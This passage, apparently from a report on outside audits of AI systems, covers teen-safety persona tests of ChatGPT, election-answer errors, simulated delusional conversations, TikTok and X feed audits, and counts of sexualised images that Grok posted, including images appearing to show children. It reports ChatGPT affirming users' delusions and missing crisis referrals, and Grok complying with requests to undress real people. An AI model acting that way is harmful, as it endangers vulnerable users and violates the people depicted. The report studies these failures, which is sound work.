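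Giving the two rates separately is an improvement, because the first is closer to what a child would get by simply asking and the second shows how easily a persistent child can get past the safeguards. But the published summary includes no sample size, grading rule or reply from OpenAI. The fall from 53 to 41 per cent also does not show progress, because the earlier figure came from the API and an older model, and nothing in the summary indicates that the prompts were the same.

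The group uses its research to campaign for regulation and ask for donations, and it says that *Fake Friend* is helping Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI. The transcripts are still real, but the group's stake in the findings is a reason to want to see the full list of prompts and the grading rule, both of which *Fake Friend* published.

### Before and after ChatGPT for Teens

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, ran a better-designed test. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections that ChatGPT switches on for accounts known or suspected to belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. The nonprofit's research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, had already tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts in July and early August. After the launch, its testers ran the same prompts again on the same kinds of accounts, more than 4,000 prompts in all,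 according to the institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*.

Geoffrey Fowler (2026) gives an account from inside the project in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*. He reports that on prompts clinical reviewers had marked as calling for a crisis resource, ChatGPT named a hotline in 33 per cent of responses before the launch and 23 per cent after it. Referrals to a specific medical or mental health professional fell from 68 to 58 per cent. ChatGPT did refuse sexual roleplay, and it more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult.

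The institute also reports that ChatGPT missed "more than one in four" warranted crisis referrals after the launch. That sounds much milder than naming a hotline only 23 per cent of the time, so a reader who saw only one of these figures would get quite a different idea of the product, although both describe the same round of testing. Presumably the figures differ because a referral could be to something other than a hotline.

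The institute set a pass mark of 95 per cent for the most serious subjects. ChatGPT fell below it on three of the five, and the institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. Any pass mark is a judgement about how much failure to tolerate, and 95 per cent seems reasonable for a child in crisis.

The before-and-after design cannot show that the teen mode caused these changes, since OpenAI could have altered the underlying model during the same weeks. Repeating the tests on adult accounts, which did not get the new mode, would help tell the two explanations apart.

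Much of the argument with OpenAI concerned alerts to parents. Testers linked more than a dozen new teenage accounts to a parent's account and discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, in some cases for an hour, but received no alerts. Alerts came only on accounts that already had weeks of sensitive conversations. Fowler counts four alerts across all the testing, while Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) gives a narrower count of two.

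OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts. It said the testing did not reflect how its teen safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). After the tests, OpenAI also disclosed that the alerts can take several hours to start working on a newly linked account.

This objection has some force, because an hour-long test on a new account cannot show whether an alert is broken or has not yet switched on. Fowler answers that the testers also saw failures well after that window, but does not say how many. OpenAI had promised notifications only in "limited high-risk situations", so which conversations qualified is debatable. But a parent who links an account in the evening would surely expect alerts to work that night, and the delay was not public until outsiders had tested the feature. The objection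 also does not apply to the hotline figures, which had nothing to do with linking accounts.

The testers also checked whether the protections would start for a child who had registered as an adult. OpenAI has a model that estimates users' ages from their behaviour. Over a week, the testers sent about 1,000 prompts from adult accounts. They talked about puberty and middle-school homework, and eventually said they were 13. None of the accounts switched to the teen mode. A developer's test of the teen mode alone would have missed this, because it would have started with the mode on.

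The institute discloses that some of its funding comes from makers of products it evaluates, and says that it keeps full editorial control.

### Questions with a right answer

Testers can grade chatbot answers more easily when an official website gives the correct ones. In October 2026, testers working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots about the logistics of voting in the US midterms. Katie McQue (2026) reported for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that 13.9 per cent of the answers were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

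The testers also applied a stricter standard and found that 5.9 per cent of answers could mislead a voter. This was less than half the share they had graded as wrong, even on a subject where graders have little to disagree about. Neither figure counts people who missed a deadline or went to the wrong place.

Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface (API), where some of Claude's election safeguards may have been inactive. The objection is fair in principle, since the API and the website can give different results. The testers replied that they had got comparable results on the website. If so, the missing safeguards cannot explain much of Claude's error rate. Microsoft did not contest the method and said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

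### Twenty turns with a delusional user

Chatbots seem to have drawn some people into delusions over long conversations, and neither a list of questions nor an hour of posing as someone in distress quite captures these cases. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), a team mostly at Princeton, tried to reproduce the beginning of such a case. They wrote 14 opening messages involving conspiracy theories, signs of mania or psychosis, and home-made science. Another language model, Kimi K2, then played the user for 20 turns, adapting to ChatGPT's replies.

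The researchers ran each opening four times, on GPT-4o and GPT-5 through both the website and the API, producing 56 conversations and 1,120 replies. On the website, research assistants copied every message across by hand. Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded each reply for four good behaviours, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and four bad ones, such as treating a delusion as true. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3, and the researchers divided the total for each behaviour by the number of turns. For example, if a grader found flattery of strength 2 in five of a conversation's 20 replies, the conversation would score 0.5 for flattery.

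On the website, GPT-4o scored three times as high as GPT-5 for bad behaviour, though GPT-5 was still sycophantic and rarely pushed back. The improvement looked larger through the API, where GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly as on the website and GPT-5 behaved somewhat better. *Fake Friend* had found the opposite for GPT-4o, with fewer harmful answers through the API, even though both teams used an API model of the same name. There may be no fixed way to convert an API score into a website score. Kirgis and colleagues also found that results from one API model reversed completely between tests two months apart.

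An average over 20 turns can hide when a model suggests outside help. On the website, the two models suggested it about equally often, but GPT-4o's suggestions started early and peaked at the fourth turn. A person whose delusion deepens over an evening may need that suggestion at the end of the conversation.

The human graders did not agree especially well. Their scores had a correlation of 0.41 for individual behaviours and 0.52 for the broader good and bad totals, where 0 means the scores were unrelated and 1 means they rose and fell together perfectly. Each human agreed more with GPT-5 than with the other human. That might be reassuring, but GPT-5 was also grading its own product. The main results held whichever grader the researchers used, so the ranking of the two models looks solid, though the size of any single score is less trustworthy.

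The simulated user is another weakness, because Kimi K2 was told to play a seeker, while a real person might have become bored, gone to bed or argued back. The researchers also used ChatGPT's temporary chats to keep one conversation from affecting the next, so the tests did not capture any effect of memory.

### Matched accounts on TikTok

Testers can't question a recommender system, which chooses the posts or videos a person sees, so their simulated user has to watch, scroll and let the feed adapt. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to test whether TikTok targets advertising at children. The EU's Digital Services Act forbids platforms to show minors advertisements based on profiling, but it defines an advertisement as something the platform itself is paid to promote. If a brand pays an influencer directly to make a video, that video falls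 outside the definition.

The researchers, at the Kempelen Institute in Slovakia, created three pairs of accounts. Each pair had one minor and one adult with the same interests, gender and location. The old housing audits used similar logic. If two applicants differ only in race, a difference in treatment is hard to explain any other way. Over ten days the accounts received 7,095 videos. The researchers used AI models that can interpret video to sort them into formal advertisements, commercial videos labelled as such by their creators, unlabelled commercial videos, and everything else. The first three categories contained 1,346 videos. The researchers then measured how closely the subject of each of these matched the interests they had given the account.

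TikTok appeared to comply with the law because minors saw fewer formal advertisements than adults, and those they saw showed no sign of profiling. But other commercial videos did match the minors' interests, and this profiling was five to eight times stronger than in the formal advertisements shown to adults. It was strongest in unlabelled videos, which a child would have the most trouble recognising as advertising.

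Three pairs of accounts is a small sample, however many videos they watched, because the videos shown to each account all depend on that account's history. A quirk in one account could affect thousands of observations. Still, the audit identified a practice that TikTok could continue while meeting its legal obligation on advertising to minors. A test limited to formal advertisements would have found no problem.

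### Handing the accounts to AI agents

These samples are small partly because human testers are slow and expensive. AI agents can now run the accounts instead. Researchers at MIT and Carnegie Mellon took this approach in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, putting 1,120 agents on X in the weeks after the 2024 US election. They wrote 14 personas from census and political survey data and gave each one 80 accounts. Each agent read every post that X recommended and decided, in character, whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or move on. In total, the agents viewed posts more than 200,000 times.

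Older sock puppets followed simple rules, and a rule often depended on the kind of user the account represented. A researcher could not then tell whether X was responding to the user's age or to the behaviour the script had assigned to that age. With agents, the behaviour can stay the same while the profile changes. The quantity the researchers wanted was

Δ = E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π],

where Y is an outcome such as the share of toxic posts in the feed, π is the persona's way of behaving, and s₀ and s₁ are two versions of the profile, say aged 25 and aged 55. E means the average over many accounts. Since π is the same in both terms, the difference should come from X's response to the stated age.

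X's recommended feed contained more toxic, polarising and right-leaning material than the feed that shows recent posts from accounts a user follows. Age, gender and location made almost no difference on average, but they did for some personas. There were about twice as many of these effects as chance would produce, so perhaps half of them are flukes. The older designs could hardly have looked for effects this specific, because a study with three pairs of accounts collects far too little data.

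The agents' behaviour adds error, because a language model playing a 55-year-old conservative may not scroll as a real one would. The paper argues that such biases cancel out because the same agent appears on both sides of the subtraction. That is true only of errors that shift both feeds equally. The biases don't cancel if X treats age differently for people who behave as real users do, and the subtraction doesn't correct the raw figures for how toxic a feed is. A similar gap appeared in the Oxford medical study, where simulated patients got much better results from chatbots than real people did.

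Automated grading adds its own errors, which matter most for rare harms. Suppose a chatbot fails in one conversation in 1,000, and an AI grader catches every failure but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless conversations. In 10,000 conversations, it would flag 10 real failures and about 100 false ones. Running a million conversations would only estimate the same wrong rate more precisely. A person has to read at least a sample of the flagged conversations and some of the unflagged ones.

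Child-safety testing is also likely to become automated. Human experts now carry out the Youth AI Safety Institute's assessments, but the institute plans to turn them into repeatable, automated tests.

### From a failure rate to harm in use

No child was in danger in any of these tests. They record flaws, and getting from there to the number of people harmed takes two more quantities. For any one kind of conversation,

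harm rate = share of all conversations of that kind × failure rate × share of failures that hurt someone.

A persona test estimates only the middle term. Suppose, generously, that the 41 per cent from *Safety Not Found* applies to every conversation in which a child raises such subjects. If one ChatGPT conversation in 1,000 is like that, harmful responses occur in about 41 of every 100,000 conversations. If it is one in a million, they occur in about 41 of every 100 million. The test cannot distinguish between these cases, and it does not estimate the third term.

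The failure rate also depends on the test script, and it can be too high or too low. Testers choose prompts they expect to cause trouble, which raises the rate. But they also stop after an hour or two, use new accounts and seldom write the way children do, any of which could hide failures that a real child would meet after months of use. Nobody can tell from the rate alone which effect is larger.

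The rate does give some idea of how easily a failure occurs. If each answer had an independent 41 per cent chance of being harmful, a child who asked five questions would have a 93 per cent chance of getting at least one harmful answer. The pattern in *Fake Friend* suggests that answers to the same question are far from independent, so repeating a question would add little to the risk. The 93 per cent figure would be more accurate for five different questions. Either way, a user would not need expertise to trigger a failure this common.

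This is enough for some disputes. If a company tells parents that a protection works, a few well-documented failures under ordinary conditions can show that it is unreliable, however many children are affected. Estimating how many children ChatGPT has harmed also requires the other two terms, and only OpenAI has the logs to estimate the first of them.

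## Counting harmful outputs that a system publishes

Grok posted its images from an account that anyone could read, whereas ChatGPT answers in private. When X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs at the end of 2025, outsiders could collect the results, work out what share were sexualised and estimate the total number. Four independent counts existed by 22 January 2026, and they at first appear to disagree widely.

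### Why outsiders could count Grok's images

xAI's Grok has its own account on X. A user could reply to somebody's photograph, tag the account and ask for an altered version, and Grok would post the result in the same thread. Fontana and colleagues point out that anyone who wanted a fake sexual image of a real person previously had to find a tool, upload a photograph, make the image in private and post it somewhere else. On X, users could do all of this with a single public reply, which made the abuse much easier but also left a record.

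In late December, X began letting users edit any posted picture with one click, and on 31 December Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times article, reported more than 4.4 million Grok images in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. The totals came from Tweet Binder, an analytics company that collects posts on X.

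Publishing a sexualised picture of a real person without their consent is also itself a harm, unlike a bad answer in a persona test. On 5 January, one woman wrote "Immediately delete this" about an altered picture of herself.

### Four counts

AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, published the first count in *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), which covered 20,000 images that Grok had posted for about 8,500 users between 25 December and 1 January. Google's Gemini model labelled each image by whether it showed a person, how old the person looked and whether they were in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini. According to these labels, 53 per cent of the images showed people in minimal attire, and 81 per cent of those people appeared to be women. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and found matching proportions, though with a sample that small they could be off by ten percentage points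 in either direction.

Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, analysed Grok's posts over 24 hours from 5 to 6 January. She found about 6,700 images an hour that were sexually suggestive or "nudifying", according to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). The other five leading websites for such material averaged 79 new undressing images an hour.

The New York Times count and the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) followed on 22 January with larger estimates. Musk had sued the Center in 2023 over its earlier research on X. The Center drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January.

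| Count | Dates | Images examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 Dec–1 Jan | 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Oh, in The Star | 24 hours, 5–6 Jan | One day's posts | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | About 6,700 an hour |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 Dec–8 Jan | 525,000, from 1–7 Jan | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 Dec–8 Jan | 20,000, at random | Photorealistic sexualised images of anyone | 65%, or 3 million |

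### Why the figures differ

Sampling error explains almost none of this. A result of 65 per cent from a random sample of 20,000 has a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points either way. The newspaper did not claim to have drawn its 525,000 images at random, but if it did, its margin would be even smaller.

The dates don't explain much of the gap between 1.8 million and 3 million either. The Center's period was two days longer, but it contained only about 200,000 more images. Even if all of those were sexualised, the gap would shrink from 1.2 million to 1 million.

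Definitions matter far more. The Times counted only women, while the Center counted men, women and children. If women appeared in 81 per cent of the Center's sexualised images, as they did in Bouchaud's sample, its figure for women alone would be about 53 per cent of all images. That would explain about half the gap between the Center's 65 per cent and the Times's 41 per cent. The rest of the gap presumably comes from what each team treated as sexual. The Center included anyone in swimwear, underwear or similarly revealing clothes, as well as sexual poses and imagery of sexual fluids. The Times used one AI model to find women and another to decide whether the image was sexual, checked a selection by hand and described its estimate as conservative.

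Bouchaud's 53 per cent and the Center's 65 per cent are harder to reconcile. The Center's definition was wider in that it included fully dressed people in sexual poses, but narrower in that it excluded cartoons and other images that did not look like photographs. Most of the week Bouchaud studied also came before the surge that began on 31 December, and the mix of requests may well have changed once millions of people were watching.

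Oh's figure of 6,700 an hour is about 161,000 a day, compared with an average of 200,000 a day in the Times estimate and about 273,000 in the Center's. If Grok posted a typical number of images on the day Oh chose, she classed about a third of them as suggestive or nudifying. That is the lowest share of the four, but it may be low only because Grok posted fewer images than usual that day.

All four teams still put the number of sexualised images above 100,000 a day or their share above 40 per cent, even though they used different tools and definitions. That is enough agreement to show that there were far more than a handful of bad screenshots, but a count to the nearest million depends on which definition is used.

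### From 101 images to 23,000

The Center found 101 sexualised images in its sample that appeared to show children. To estimate the number on X, it multiplied the share in the sample by the total:

4.6 million × 101 / 20,000 ≈ 23,000.

Each image in the sample therefore stands for about 230 on X, so including or missing one by chance shifts the estimate by about 230. Another random sample of 20,000 would have contained a number slightly different from 101. For rare cases, the standard deviation of the count is close to its square root, which here is about 10. Roughly 95 per cent of samples fall within two standard deviations of the true average, so 101 is compatible with an average of about 81 to 121. Multiplying by 230 gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The Center's table gives the estimate as 23,338, which is more precise than a sample of this size can support.

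The same arithmetic helps compare the Center's count of children with that of AI Forensics. Gemini classified 2 per cent of Bouchaud's images as showing someone aged 18 or younger, but this group included 18-year-olds and children in ordinary clothes. Bouchaud checked the group by hand and found 30 images of young women or girls in minimal attire. A count of 30 is compatible with an average of about 19 to 41, well below the Center's 81 to 121. Something other than chance must explain the difference, such as the dates, the Center's wider definition or how each team judged the ages of people who may not be real.

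### When the classifier is wrong

The sampling range assumes that every label is correct. Nobody can look at millions of images, or would want to, so all these teams relied on AI classifiers, and classifiers make mistakes. Two quantities describe them. Sensitivity is the share of truly sexualised images that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of harmless images that it correctly leaves alone. If p is the true share of sexualised images, then

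observed share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

The first term is the real cases that the classifier catches and the second is its false alarms. Solving for p gives the standard correction:

p = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If a hypothetical classifier had a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent, an observed share of 65 per cent would give a corrected share of 0.60/0.85, or about 71 per cent, and the Center's total would rise from 3 million to nearly 3.3 million. If the sensitivity were instead 95 per cent and the specificity 85 per cent, the corrected share would be 0.50/0.80, or 62.5 per cent, and the total would fall to about 2.9 million.

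The Center published neither value in its summary. It reported an F1 score of 95 per cent, which combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged images that are correctly flagged. F1 is a reasonable measure of a classifier's quality, but it doesn't show whether the classifier's count is too high or too low. The two invented classifiers have nearly the same F1, about 93 or 94 per cent, yet one overcounts and the other undercounts. At the extremes, an F1 of 95 per cent could mean that the classifier missed nothing and a tenth of its flags were false, or that it raised no false alarms and missed a tenth of the real cases. The true total would then lie between about 2.7 and 3.3 million, assuming that the Center measured F1 on images like those in its sample. This possible error of about 300,000 in either direction is ten times the sampling error, and a larger sample would not reduce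 it.

As with rare chatbot failures, false alarms can outnumber the real cases when a category is rare. A classifier with a specificity of 99.5 per cent (an invented figure) would raise about 100 false alarms among 20,000 images with no sexualised children, nearly as many as the 101 images the Center counted. The Center's researchers looked at the flagged images and kept those in which the person was clearly under 18, which should have removed most false alarms. But nobody reviewed the images that the software didn't flag, so any real cases among them would have been missed. If the process caught only 80 per cent of the real cases (also an invented figure) and raised no false alarms, the estimate would rise to about 29,000, and the sampling range would shift and widen to roughly 24,000 to 35,000. So if the reviewers judged ages correctly, 23,000 is more likely to be too low than too high.

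In a later study, Fontana and colleagues used an open model, Qwen3.5, to screen 50,041 conversations in which Grok made an image. Qwen3.5 flagged 2,643 as cases where a user had asked for intimate imagery of a real person and Grok had complied. A human annotator reviewed all of these and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05 per cent of the total. Without that review, the rate would have been 5.3 per cent.

The researchers think the model missed few cases, because its recall (sensitivity) was about 98 per cent on a test set. That may be too optimistic. The test set held 100 flagged and 100 unflagged conversations, but in the full data unflagged conversations outnumbered flagged ones by about 18 to 1. A single missed case among the 100 unflagged conversations would be enough to produce a recall of about 98 per cent. If 1 in 100 of all 47,398 unflagged conversations were missed cases, the total would rise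 by about 470, and the overall rate would be nearer 4 per cent than 3. One case is far too few to base an estimate on, but it means the published range of 2.94 to 3.05 per cent is much narrower than the real uncertainty.

### What the counts leave out

That published range reflects only doubt about consent. In 57 of the 1,526 confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture, and excluding these cases lowers the rate to 2.94 per cent. The researchers could not verify users' identities, so the wording of the request is only a proxy for consent.

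None of the January totals measured consent. The Center did not collect the prompts or the original pictures, and it said it could not tell how many images lacked the subject's consent, how many started from a photograph, or how many of those photographs were already sexualised. Some of the 3 million images may show adults who asked for the edit, or people Grok invented. Bouchaud offers indirect evidence that many of the people shown did not ask for the edit. About 95 per cent of the posts that tagged Grok were replies, and in 97.5 per cent of those replies the person tagging Grok had not written the original post. But these figures cover every kind of request, including requests to check a fact.

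OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, drops the caveat and calls all 3 million images non-consensual. The entry is dated the day after the Center published. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. The Center's figure was an estimate, not a minimum, and it covered sexualised images, including images of children in swimwear, many of which may not meet the legal definition of abuse material.

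A count of images also doesn't measure how many people made them or appear in them. Fontana and colleagues traced their 1,526 cases to 839 users, nine of whom were responsible for a fifth of the cases. One person was the target in 86 per cent of the conversations, and 81 per cent of the targets appeared to be women. The model classed nearly a quarter of targets as private individuals, though its labels for people's public roles matched human labels only 52 per cent of the time. Nobody has published an estimate of how many different people appear in the 3 million images from January.

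Deleted posts are another gap. The Delft team could not retrieve the images in 1,436 conversations, perhaps because the users or X had removed them, and abusive images seem more likely than most to be removed. If all the missing images were abusive, which is surely too pessimistic, the rate would be 5.8 per cent.

The counts above cover only Grok's account on X, and their largest omission is private use. Grok also has its own app and website, where images do not automatically appear in public. In January AI Forensics examined about 2,000 conversations from this separate service and described them in *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). Most of the material showed nudity or sexual activity, and it was far more explicit than what Grok posted on X. These conversations show what the service could produce, but not how often. *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok* (heise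 online) reports that the material that first drew attention to the website had turned up in Google's search results, and links that reach a search engine are not a random sample of what people do in private.

### After X restricted the tool

On 9 January X limited Grok's image generation on the platform to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced technical restrictions on editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothes. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, X blocked these edits everywhere but blocked newly generated images of the same kind only where they were illegal.

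AI Forensics repeated its measurement and found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10 per cent by 13–14 January. The total number of images had also dropped, so the number of sexualised ones must have fallen more steeply than their share. It is less clear which measure caused the fall. Most of it seems to have come before X announced the technical restrictions, so X may have introduced some of them early, or paying users may have asked for different things. Paying users generated 22 per cent of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards.

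The restrictions did not apply to Grok's own app and website. On 19 January AI Forensics was still finding images there of people who appeared to be minors, and reported them to French regulators. On X, 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still up as of 15 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, and some images remained online after X had taken down the posts containing them.

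Fontana and colleagues collected all their data after these changes, between 19 February and 27 March. Their 3 per cent is not comparable with the earlier figures of 65 and 10 per cent. They counted conversations in which a user explicitly asked for intimate imagery of a real person and got it, whereas the January studies counted any image with enough bare skin or a sexual enough pose. Because they had no earlier data of their own, they could not tell whether the abuse had grown or shrunk, but they could show that it had not stopped. Cases appeared throughout the period, and on one day they exceeded 6 per cent of image conversations.

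The sampling may also underrepresent busy periods. Ten accounts visited Grok's public replies page at random times and took the latest 20 or so conversations each time, so a conversation posted during a rush was less likely to be selected than one posted in a quiet hour. If abuse comes in bursts, its true rate would be somewhat higher.

In June, WIRED found that Grok's website was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of prominent women, and xAI removed the links that WIRED's reporters had found, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). As with the January material from the website, this shows that the problem persisted but not how common it was.

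### The company's answer and the official response

X and xAI did not answer the New York Times's request for comment on its count. X had said the week before that it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity, and Musk had warned on 3 January that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. xAI, since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, has continued to blame users. In July it filed its first lawsuit against a user, accusing a South Carolina man of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). By November it had filed at least three such lawsuits.

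That month the company said that the people responsible had broken its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", and that it had "acted promptly" to tighten them (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*). The January evidence does not fit this well. AI Forensics found that plain requests were enough, with no need to circumvent anything, and the technical restrictions came sixteen days after use of the editing feature took off on 29 December. However, the company was talking about explicit images and images of minors. Most of the pictures in the January counts were probably neither, so the statement does not address them.

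Governments responded quickly at first. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, before any of the four counts had appeared, and the European Commission ordered X on 8 January to preserve its documents about Grok. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia blocked it the next day. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general opened one two days later. The Commission then began a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create.

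Progress since then has been slower. Vergnolle, writing on 3 December 2026, treats the Commission's case as undecided. She found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and that one had rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". An EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect the same week, but she doubts new rules will help if regulators don't enforce the existing ones.

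According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom announced its own outside test, a behavioural audit of X and Grok planned for February and March. It has since narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content, as Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* explains, and must issue a provisional notice before making a final decision against X. Limits in the Online Safety Act prevent the investigation from covering xAI itself, according to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law*.

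On 23 November Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies under consumer protection laws, alleging that the companies had left out standard safeguards and misled the public about later fixes. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reports that both lawsuits rely heavily on investigative reporting by news outlets. Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation and would have to prove the number of violations in court. The January estimates can't be used for that number because they count images, and the violations Virginia alleges are misleading statements to consumers.

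## Chat logs and other records that users hand over

Most chatbot conversations are private, so outsiders cannot collect them the way they collected Grok's public posts. Persona tests avoid this problem by using invented users, but they cannot show what happened to real ones. To learn that, researchers have to ask people for their conversations. This is a form of data donation, in which users give researchers their own records, such as chat logs, viewing histories or pay statements. The method is older than ChatGPT, and people first used it to study recommender systems and gig work.

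### YouTube videos and Uber fares

In 2020 Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, released RegretsReporter, a browser extension that let people report YouTube videos they wished they hadn't seen. Mozilla deliberately let users decide what counted as a regret. By May 2021, 37,380 people had installed the extension and volunteers had sent in 3,362 reports, on videos ranging from Covid misinformation to a sexualised parody of *Toy Story*. Research assistants at the University of Exeter compared the videos with YouTube's rules and estimated that YouTube should not have hosted or recommended 12.2 per cent of them. Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021) describes these judgements as subjective.

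Mozilla blamed YouTube's algorithm, partly because 71 per cent of the reports concerned videos that YouTube had recommended. That figure is weak evidence on its own, because YouTube says recommendations account for at least 70 per cent of viewing time, so recommended videos would attract roughly that share of reports even if they were no worse than the rest. Stronger evidence is that volunteers were 40 per cent more likely to report a recommended video than one they had searched for, a comparison that accounts for how much of each they watched.

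YouTube later removed about 9 per cent of the recommended videos that volunteers had reported. By then, the removed videos had 160 million views in total. The removals may have had nothing to do with Mozilla's project. According to the web version of Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets*, all the reports came from 1,662 people, about 4 per cent of those who installed the extension. The other 96 per cent may have seen nothing they regretted, or may have seen something and not reported it.

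Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FairFare*, avoided part of this problem by collecting complete records. They worked with a Colorado drivers' union that wanted to know Uber's "take rate", the share of a fare that the company keeps:

take rate = platform fees / (passenger's price − tips).

Drivers knew what they earned from a ride but usually not what the passenger had paid. The researchers first considered putting a QR code in each car so passengers could enter the price. Drivers pointed out that a passenger might complain and Uber might then suspend the driver's account. The team instead used Argyle, a payroll data service that could fetch a driver's whole ride history, including prices, with the driver's permission. To check the data, one researcher drove another around, and they compared Argyle's figures with what each had seen in the app.

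The union recruited 45 drivers, whose records covered 76,625 rides. Uber's average take rate, the share of the fare it kept, was 30 per cent. In a survey, drivers had guessed 55 per cent, but the actual rate for those drivers was 33 per cent. The researchers dropped rides on which Uber lost money, so their average somewhat overstates what the company kept overall. But no driver could submit only the worst rides, so the average is a real rate for these 45 people, though not necessarily for all Uber drivers.

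Colorado passed a law in June 2024 that requires rideshare companies to show what the passenger paid and what the driver received. It doesn't cap the share the company keeps. Union organisers told Calacci and colleagues that the donated ride data had helped them in negotiations, though the researchers could not trace any particular wording in the law to it. The organisers found individual rides on which Uber had kept at least 80 per cent more useful than the averages, which were lower than their members believed. By November 2024, more than 500 drivers across the country had donated data on over 800,000 rides. Others remained wary, with some reason, since Uber could still try to use a court order to learn who had taken part.

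### Collecting chat histories

Researchers have more to interpret in a chat history, which may cover someone's medical problems, marriage and work, than in a fare, which is a single number.

Researchers begin by recruiting people to share their records. Some projects use Clickworker, a website that pays people for small online tasks. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* used ChatGPT and Gemini histories from a commercial data provider that paid users who opted in. European data protection law gives people a right to their own records, and 300 users exercised that right for *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026).

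Donors have to know what they are agreeing to before they hand anything over. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) used a consent form to request people's full ChatGPT history, warn them that a breach of confidentiality was still possible, and tell them they could withdraw at any time. Donors then download their history from ChatGPT and upload it to the researchers. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which covered India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, a script in the donor's browser removed names and email addresses before the upload.

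Removing names does not make a long chat history anonymous, because a person's job, town and illness may together identify them. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) studies what someone could still infer from such records. To protect donors, *How People Use ChatGPT* paraphrases its examples, leaves out exact ages, drug names and places, and keeps the raw conversations private. As a result, other researchers cannot reread the evidence.

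The next step is coding, which means labelling messages according to written definitions, such as "the user expresses suicidal intent". A language model can label far more messages than people can. The researchers then check its labels by having people label a sample without seeing the model's answers.

Real chat histories tend to be longer than the exchanges in most tests. The conversations in *Bowling with ChatGPT* averaged 6.0 turns, compared with 1.7 in WildChat, a large public collection of anonymous chats. They also spanned 16.6 hours on average, compared with 0.2 in WildChat, because people return to old conversations.

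### Nineteen people who reported harm

The most detailed study of chatbot delusions so far, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), analysed donated logs containing 391,562 messages from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The team, mostly at Stanford, advertised a survey between September 2025 and January 2026. Journalists referred some participants, and the Human Line Project, a support group, supplied some of the logs. OpenAI contributed a gift and free use of its models to the research.

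The researchers excluded eight logs in other languages, files they could not read and logs with no sign of delusions. Of the remaining messages whose model they could identify, most came from conversations with GPT-4o. About half the participants believed they had made a scientific breakthrough, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half discussed whether the AI was sentient. One participant began by writing a screenplay with a chatbot and fell in love with a character it was playing. Another died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

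Members of the team, which included a psychiatrist, read logs and drew up 53 codes, which they revised down to 28. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then read each message, along with the three before it, and scored how well each relevant code fitted from 0 to 10. Most codes needed a score of at least 7 to count, but those about self-harm and violence, and a few others, needed at least 9.

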